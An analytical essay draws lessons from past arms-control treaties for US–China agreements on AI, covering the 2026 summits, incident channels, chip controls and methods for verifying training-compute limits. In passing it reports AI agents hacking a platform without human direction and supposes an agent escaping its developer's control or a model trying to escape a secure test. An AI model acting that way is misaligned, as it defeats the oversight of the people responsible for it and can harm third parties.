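The Washington treaty fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It had no inspections and did not need them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. Spies could miss a ship that was slightly overweight, but a small excess hardly mattered. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. It ended because the Japanese government no longer wanted it, and better inspection could not have prevented that.

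The Incidents at Sea Agreement restricted how American and Soviet warships behaved without reducing either navy. In the 1960s the two sides' warships had trailed each other at close range and pointed their guns at each other. The agreement banned mock attacks, required ships to keep a safe distance, and set up a yearly meeting where officers reviewed complaints. A captain whose ship was the target of a breach knew immediately, so reciprocity could work much as it had in the trenches Axelrod described. Deliberate breaches were still possible, and in 1988 two Soviet ships rammed American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

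Vaynman and Volpe recommend this kind of agreement for technologies in the dead zone. States would limit behaviour they can observe and leave capabilities alone. They acknowledge that the victim of a violation could respond only after the damage is done. That delay might be tolerable for a rule against AI attacks on hospital networks, provided the victim can tell who attacked. Such an agreement would be of little use against a secret training run that gave one side a decisive lead.

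The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) covered small missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. Soviet officials refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories.

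The second round succeeded with a narrower design. Each side would let inspectors monitor one missile production site, where a sensor at the exit could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals objected to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides knew the system could miss some violations.

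The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was easier to verify because long-range missiles, submarines and bombers are large and few. Each government told the other how many it had and where they were, and inspectors visited bases to check samples of the data, so a false declaration about any site could be discovered.

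The Biological Weapons Convention had none of this. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Moscow blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments got firm evidence of the programme's scale only when one of its directors defected in 1989, fourteen years after the convention came into force. With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 used earlier, a state with an annual δ of 0.95 can tolerate a detection lag of at most thirteen years.

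A lack of inspections also leaves honest states under suspicion. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, said later that he had believed the Americans were running one too. Negotiations to add inspections to the convention began in the 1990s and failed in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to biotechnology itself, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and partly to ordinary disputes over trade secrets, biodefence and export controls.

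The Montreal Protocol is the best example of linkage. Its parties agreed not to trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join lost customers and suppliers. A fund paid poorer members to switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the air, without entering factories. In 2018 they reported an unexplained rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, and other researchers soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. AI training leaves no comparable trace in the air.

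The Montreal Protocol's success is weaker evidence for cooperation among rival states' AI systems than it appears. American chemical companies expected to profit from substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting use of these chemicals would benefit the country even if it acted alone. This was close to what Keohane calls harmony. No country could gain a military advantage by secretly making refrigerants, either.

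### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation while promising to respect the numerical limits. The United States then stopped sharing its own data. Here linkage between issues undermined cooperation instead of supporting it, because a war and the sanctions that followed ended the monitoring of a treaty that dealt with neither.

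New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. If there was such a deal, it did not lead to negotiations. On 5 August, six months after the treaty expired, *How the American "Best" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cited a source who said there was no dialogue at all. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

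Moscow had offered to keep respecting the limits. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticises President Trump for turning the offer down. The administration wanted a new agreement that would include China, which has always refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

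By contrast, the American policy institute NIPP (2026), an opponent of arms control, sees in the treaties' decline evidence that the United States is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and so keeps to agreements long after the other side has stopped. The INF case gives this some support, since the United States withdrew five years after publicly accusing Russia of a violation. It responded much faster when Russia suspended New START, but that breach was open and needed no proof.

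The dispute over China's place in a new nuclear treaty has a counterpart in AI. The side that is behind does not want to lock in its inferiority, and the leader does not want to accept limits while a competitor catches up. Vaynman and Volpe think China may consider nuclear limits once it reaches parity. If Beijing takes the same view of AI, it may be least willing to accept a cap while it is behind, which is also when Washington has the most to offer.

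### Conditions for lasting cooperation and whether AI meets them

The limits that lasted mostly applied to things that states could count. AI partly meets this condition, because chips and data centres are physical objects and a large training run needs many thousands of chips. But algorithms and model weights are information, and a company can copy a model onto a few drives without outsiders noticing. An agreement on computing power could therefore resemble START, while a ban on possessing certain models would have the weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention.

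Slow breakout mattered as much, because a navy that started an illegal battleship gave its rivals years to respond. Building a secret data centre also takes time, but a country that already has the chips can simply switch them to a prohibited use. In this respect AI is closer to interwar air power, which the American delegation gave up on limiting because nobody could separate the civilian aircraft industry from military use. Better algorithms add to the problem by letting fewer chips achieve the same result.

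The American–Soviet treaties needed only two parties, and the Washington treaty needed five. A small agreement on AI is possible today because two countries lead the field. But the INF Treaty and New START both suffered because a third country was growing stronger outside them, and AI models spread much faster than missiles. *Governing dual-use technologies*, a set of case studies from 2024, suggests a compromise in which a broad agreement gives the leading AI nations permanent seats or extra voting power.

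Domestic support is harder to judge. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, stresses that neither number came from a seismologist. Each government had made a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept. Opponents of a ban could always describe some way to muffle an explosion and demand more certainty. That year's treaty left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections. A cap on AI training would invite the same argument, because someone can always imagine a training run too small or too scattered for inspectors to find.

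Political upheaval can sometimes help rivals reach an agreement, according to Vaynman's book. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in a treaty. But if a new leader or a scandal makes the rival harder to predict, the government may take a chance on cooperation, as long as strict monitoring limits the risk. She gives the example of the INF Treaty, reached when Gorbachev was changing Soviet politics and the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Reagan. Her argument is about when states sign agreements, though, and a later upheaval can end one, as Japan's departure from the naval treaties showed.

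By these criteria, limits on AI are less likely to last than limits on battleships or missile silos, but more likely to last than limits on biological weapons. Hardware offers the best basis for limits on AI, but their main weakness is how quickly permitted hardware can do forbidden work.

### How much the treaties themselves achieved

Coe and Vaynman note that their cases cover almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, which makes the cases important, but they come from only three settings. Vaynman's data provide a larger sample of 225 agreements, but few of these set demanding limits between equally matched rivals.

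Negotiators also chose to limit battleships and silos because they could already see them, so the good record of those treaties may be due as much to the choice of what to limit as to the rules. This resembles the objection that states comply with shallow agreements because those agreements require little. The failed talks on armies and anti-satellite weapons partly answer it, since they at least show what happened when states attempted something harder.

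A signed treaty does not prove that both sides wanted restraint. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer distinguishes agreements that aim at disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival, and finds all three aims in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. If so, some of their cooperation depended on a shared interest in preserving that dominance. The United States and China may share a similar interest in dominating AI, but companies and governments elsewhere would have good reason to resist agreements that served it.

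Nuclear deterrence is the most serious alternative to treaties as an explanation for the peace between the superpowers. Wolfsthal (2020) defends the treaties in *Why Arms Control?* but also credits diplomatic and military decisions and "a good deal of luck" for the peace. The evidence that treaties reduced weapons is better than the evidence that they prevented war, because inspectors could watch crews destroy the missiles. But the Soviet economy was failing, so Moscow might have cut its forces without a treaty.

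If deterrence was the main reason the Cold War rivals cooperated, their record gives less reason to expect cooperation on AI, because a threat of nuclear retaliation for a secret training run is hardly credible.

The expiry of New START will provide some evidence. If the American and Russian arsenals stay near 1,550 deployed warheads for years without a treaty, the limit probably did little more than record what both governments already wanted. If the arsenals grow quickly, the treaty is more likely to have held them back, although the growth of China's forces will make the comparison harder to interpret.

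## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the pledge in their published accounts of the meeting, but they did not agree on a way to verify it. The pledge required little change from either government, since neither was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons on its own. It was therefore closer to what Keohane calls harmony, in which states' interests already align, than to cooperation, in which states adjust their policies to accommodate each other.

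American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva that May to discuss AI risks, but they held no second round before Biden left office. President Donald Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

### The Washington summit

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

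After the visit, each government published its own list of results. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has almost the same two items but calls the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term, Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

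The choice of term hardly matters for a conversation, but it could decide whether a treaty limiting "super intelligence" covered today's chatbots or only systems that nobody has built yet.

Neither list defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In July, for example, some 700 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human direction. The published texts do not make clear whether Washington should have warned Beijing about an attack like that.

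The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A month later, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

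Both lists also cover matters other than AI. The two countries agreed to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods and to continue a new Board of Trade. They extended a trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. China's list adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) also reports that China promised to import American coal and that work continues on American complaints about the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons.

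*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place as part of the September round of trade consultations. Trade officials are well placed to exchange concessions on tariffs for concessions on chips, but they are less likely to know how their own militaries use AI.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

The dialogue was supposed to meet again in November. The meeting was still due on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the meeting took place that month or settled anything.

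Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent described a more specific result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions from one interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first would cover a drone's choice of route, while the last might allow AI to run an operation alone once a human had started it.

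The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military uses. Both governments published the narrower nuclear pledge in 2024, whereas the main evidence for the 2026 military pledge so far is Bessent's description. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military pledge would work.

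"Involved" is as vague as "major". If a commander has twenty seconds to approve forty targets chosen by an AI system, a human is involved, but with half a second for each target, the system has in effect made the decision. The pledge also does not restrict AI advisers, since a minister who picks from five options written by a biased model is clearly involved. It would probably not cover two cyber-defence agents fighting on a company's servers either, unless both governments count that as a major military action.

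Checking such a pledge would be very difficult. An observer could not tell from a missile's flight whether an officer or a program had ordered the launch, and a government could remove the human from a system by changing its software. The pledge might still help if both governments would rather keep humans in charge and would automate only out of fear that the other was about to. In that situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, even an imperfect sign of the rival's intentions can be useful. But if automation gives a real advantage in combat, the pledge does not reduce the temptation to automate.

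### Chips and copied models

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. The best chip that American firms can get a licence to sell to China is still Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called "second tier".

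The US government also accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. By May 2026, Kratsios had written a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal them, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of malicious distillation. The agencies said this was probably done with the knowledge of the Chinese government, which called the accusation groundless.

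The September lists contain no rule about distillation, so the two governments have no shared standard for judging what happened, and they also disagree about the facts. An American official could see the chip rule as a fair response to theft, while a Chinese official could see it as an attempt to keep China behind and treat it as the first hostile move. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up.

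### Linkage or barrier?

The published results do not create issue linkage between trade and AI, because they do not make the tariff cuts conditional on either country's conduct in AI and set no limits on AI that either could break.

The two governments seem to be keeping AI separate from trade. Trump and Xi met on the day the chip rule took effect, and Bessent said their military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". This separation kept a chip dispute from ending the AI talks. It also means neither side would automatically lose anything in trade for behaving badly on AI.

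Losing the tariff deal would be a weak threat in any case. The deal covers non-strategic imports, including some farm products on the Chinese side and mostly consumer goods on the American side. A hypothetical tariff cut of ten percentage points would save importers in each country about $3 billion a year. A government that expected a lasting lead from a secret AI project would be unlikely to give up the project to keep those savings.

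Chips would be a much stronger incentive. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Washington could offer to restore some access to it in return for limits on training that are subject to inspection. Renting out computing power suits such a deal better than selling chips, because a provider can cut off a customer that cheats but cannot take back chips that have reached China.

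This reward would help China in the field where Washington most wants to stay ahead, so concern for relative gains would make the offer unattractive to the Americans even if China kept its side of the bargain. The offer may also become less valuable to China over time. Bessent said that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

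China also has leverage. In 2025 it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs, and a year later the White House was still trying to restore normal shipments. That dispute was about trade, but it shows that China can respond to American actions in one area by harming American interests in another. At present, American chip controls mainly hinder China's progress. They could become part of a bargain only if the United States said what China would have to do to have them eased.

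### Four tests of the arrangements

An institution can support reciprocity by defining what counts as a breach, sharing information, monitoring conduct or helping to punish cheating. This section includes the chip controls for comparison, although they are an American law and not an agreement.

| Arrangement | Defines a breach? | Shares information? | Monitors? | Punishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
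| AI dialogue | No | What each side chooses to tell | No | No |
| Incident channel | No | If one side sends a warning | No | No |
| Pledge on military AI | Only loosely | No | No | No |
| American chip controls | Yes, in American law | No | Yes, by American officials | Yes, under American law |

The arrangements that both countries accept provide for little more than sharing information, and each side decides what to share. Only the unilateral controls have definite rules and penalties.

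Voluntary warnings can still be useful. If an American AI agent escaped its developer's control and damaged a Chinese port's computers, China might mistake the accident for an attack. Admitting the accident could embarrass Washington and reveal secrets, but a crisis based on a false accusation might do it ten times as much harm. If so, and if a warning would prevent the crisis, Washington should send one whenever it thinks the chance of such a crisis is above 10 per cent.

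The two governments would therefore use the channel to report accidents that the other was likely to notice anyway. A laboratory that caught a model trying to escape from a secure test would have little reason to tell its own government, and that government would have little reason to tell a rival. Yet such a near miss might reveal more about the dangers of advanced AI than an accident that damaged a port.

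A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. A warning is more believable if it comes before the victim notices the incident, because an attacker would usually wait to see whether anyone noticed. Suppose that half of all incidents are accidents and half are attacks, and that governments give such an early warning in 60 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks. The victim should then put the chance of an accident at 92 per cent if it received an early warning and 30 per cent if it did not.

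Once governments expect warnings, they become suspicious of silence. That suspicion could do harm if a company hid an accident from its own government, or if nobody answered the telephone. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Clear duties for companies and a staffed office on each side would probably improve the channel more than another statement by the two presidents.

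### A habit of talking, or empty talk

Supporters of the talks do not expect them to limit AI soon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that an incident channel requires only that the countries recognise shared vulnerabilities, not that they first trust each other. Named contacts and agreed ways of classifying incidents could help the two countries establish the facts before either reacts.

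Sustained dialogue may also reveal common interests. In Hass and Edelman's *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years of unofficial talks with Chinese experts to discuss the value of such dialogue, including on shared fears of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is a precedent for regular meetings that continued despite changes in the wider relationship, but it gave naval officers specific rules to discuss.

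Some former American officials make a more self-interested case for the talks, which they think would give Washington insight into Beijing's AI advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument may win support in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less, so the transparency–security trade-off can arise even in talks.

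Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the channel would be easy to set up but doubts that the two sides will use it effectively. He notes that the private sector is not included, and expects companies in both countries to keep seeking an advantage. The slow pace also supports this doubt, since two months after announcing the channel, the leaders had still not defined even the "minimum" guardrails they favoured.

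Much also depends on Trump and Xi themselves. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the September plans for working-level and military talks as an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". But the Geneva talks of 2024 did not continue after the US president changed, and the new dialogue has not yet been through such a change.

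For now, the talks are better evidence that both governments want to avoid accidents than that either is willing to give anything up. They require so little that even governments determined to race would have reason to attend. A regular timetable, a written definition of an incident and a prompt warning about an embarrassing accident would each be stronger evidence that the two governments were making a habit of cooperating.

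### The United Nations and the laboratories

Outside the bilateral talks, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of forty experts who assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments and other groups discuss policy. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can impose rules. The panel could give rival governments a shared account of the dangers, but the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it may not accept their findings.

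AI companies have made some of the most specific proposals for limits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and argued that this would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States.

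On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter in one place and one ninth in another, its perplexity over the two is the square root of 4 × 9, or 6.

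Such a number would give laboratories a definite threshold, which the two governments lack. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

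If two American companies that both favour limits disagree about how to measure a model's ability, two rival governments will probably find it harder to agree. A limit that covered only American laboratories would also give Chinese ones a chance to catch up. To include Chinese laboratories, the companies would need a measure that outsiders could check without obtaining the model, and some assurance that neither government would order its laboratories to ignore the limit.

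## Checking a rival's chips, data centres and training runs

Outsiders might be able to check how much computing went into a model without obtaining the model itself. Shavit (2023) proposes a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Software on each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep enough records of each training run to show inspectors how those weights were produced. Inspectors would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. The scheme would not affect home computers, and it would keep models and data private.

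Most later proposals also start from chips, because algorithms and data are too easy to copy and electricity has countless other uses.

### What a limit on training would require

Suppose the United States and China agree that no training run in either country may use more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). Nvidia's H100 chip is the usual yardstick for computing power. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, 10,000 of them would reach the limit in about 290 days.

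Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, divide such a problem into four claims that each country would have to prove:

- Its declared training runs happened as declared.
- Those runs obeyed the rules.
- Its declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- It has no large stock of undeclared chips that it could use to break the rules.

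A cheat will lie about whatever is hardest to check. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in declared data centres but only 20 per cent in hidden ones, a careful cheat would use a hidden one, and raising the detection rate in declared centres to 99 per cent would not stop them.

### Declaring and counting chips

Each government would begin by listing its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors could then check the list, which would prove nothing by itself. A rival could also use the list to target missiles, a risk that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted under START I.

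Inspectors could then visit the sites and compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the list. If a country declares a million chips and has secretly moved 10,000 elsewhere, a random check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it has moved only 1,000, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

This assumes that inspectors can choose any chip at short notice and that nobody can fake a chip's identity. A successful check proves where the chips are, but not what they have been computing. The check also exposes the layout of the building and whatever else the owner keeps there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

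Random checks cannot find chips that a government never listed, so inspectors would also need production records. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think tracking chips from these factories onwards would be enough to stop new ones from disappearing, but they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's controls. Chinese firms are also trying to develop their own chips, so inspectors would need access to factories in China too.

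Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and the rest to small or unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of those are presumably scattered among ordinary businesses, but just 1 per cent of them, or 10,000 chips, would be enough to break the 10²⁶ limit in 290 days.

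### Finding undeclared data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and has to remove the same amount of heat, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program examining satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

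Electricity records can help inspectors find hidden data centres, which draw power steadily day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States. Suppose that 500 sites have suspicious power use and only one hides a forbidden data centre. A test that flags 90 per cent of hidden data centres and 5 per cent of innocent sites would flag about 25 innocent ones, so a flagged site would have less than a 4 per cent chance of hiding a data centre. That would justify asking for a visit but not resuming an arms race, so inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites.

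People who work on a secret AI project may expose it even if satellites miss it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on its first Gemini models. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if 20 people know. The real chances are unlikely to be independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them. For this reason, Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes would be.

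AI is likely to make this kind of detection harder, because a secret project needs fewer researchers as AI systems take over more of the research. People still have to build and maintain the data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a determined state concealing sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that the extreme option of hiding a data centre underwater is feasible but very demanding, mainly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. Underground sites would be easier to maintain. No single method would reliably find an underwater site, and its construction would be easier to detect than the finished data centre.

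How serious a hidden site is depends on the limit an agreement sets on training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review set the limit a thousand times higher.

| Limit on a training run | Time for 1,000 H100s to reach it | Time for 10,000 | Time for 100,000 |
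|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

To enforce the highest of these limits, inspectors need to find only large sites, which satellites can spot unless the owners conceal them well. To enforce the lowest, they would have to find data centres that look like supermarkets. A stricter limit may be safer, but it is much harder to check, which is why Scher and colleagues would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s.

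### Checking what declared chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. One method is to repeat part of a training run. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records the code and data used in between. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random, rerun them on chips they trust and check whether they get approximately the same weights. The records also show how many operations the whole run took.

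If a rerun matches the developer's records, that is good evidence that the declared run happened, unless the developer forged records that reproduce correctly. Researchers have proposed tests for such forgeries but have not solved the problem. Rerunning also requires putting the developer's most valuable secrets, its weights, code and data, on the inspectors' chips. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a secure room. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, and the inspected side would control what leaves the room, letting out little more than whether the rerun matched.

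Even a reliable check that chips did their declared work cannot show that they did nothing else. Suppose the operator of a data centre with 100,000 H100s declares that the chips spent 100 days answering customers' questions, but the work needed only 70. The other 30 days would be enough for a forbidden training run. Inspectors therefore need to account for nearly all the chips' time, which they could do by measuring electricity use or data traffic.

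Electricity use can reveal undeclared work because a busy chip draws more power than an idle one, and training a model produces a different pattern from serving customers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an H200, a successor to the H100, during training, serving and work unrelated to AI. Some of the recordings contain training hidden inside declared serving. But a cheat in a real data centre could mix many kinds of work across thousands of chips. Power readings expose little about a model, but they are too imprecise to rule out a small amount of hidden work.

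Network taps, which record the data passing between chips or servers, can give a more detailed picture. To keep the data secret, a tap can record only a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the data. In practice, nobody can alter the data without changing the code. If inspectors later ask about a particular moment, the developer can supply the original data to a secure computer, which checks that it matches the fingerprint. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this for all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, even if neither side trusts the other's processors. The proposal does not address undeclared chips. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues warn that these taps would require companies to redesign some hardware.

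Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit short of switching the chips off depends on verified accounts of how the chips are used. For example, a rule that delayed the use of new models inside a company would fail if the company could run them on unmonitored chips.

How accurate an audit of computing must be depends on the rule it enforces. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose auditing AI companies' own computing records, and think that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. In a country with a million H100s, 6 per cent is 60,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 48 days, so an error that size could hide a breach of a ban on such runs. But Dean and Larsen want to limit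 the share of computing that companies spend on making AI more capable. In their example this share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, and an error of 6 percentage points could not hide a company's failure to make so large a cut. Rivals may therefore be able to verify a general slowdown before they can verify a ban on individual large runs.

### Chips that report on themselves

Inspectors would learn most if the chips recorded their own activity. Two existing security features could together generate signed certificates showing which code and data had produced a model. Secure boot stops a chip from starting with unapproved software, and confidential computing lets a chip run an agreed program on secret data without revealing the data to the other side.

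The certificates would be only as trustworthy as the chips, whose security record is poor. According to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. Manufacturers cannot repair many hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

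Rival states also have to consider who made the chips. American legislators have proposed a Chip Security Act that would require advanced American chips to verify their location, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. This would make smuggling harder, but China might reasonably wonder what other information the chips could send and whether the United States could switch them off. The United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese chip that certified China's compliance. Neither country can resolve these doubts by inspecting a finished chip, because fully examining an advanced chip destroys it.

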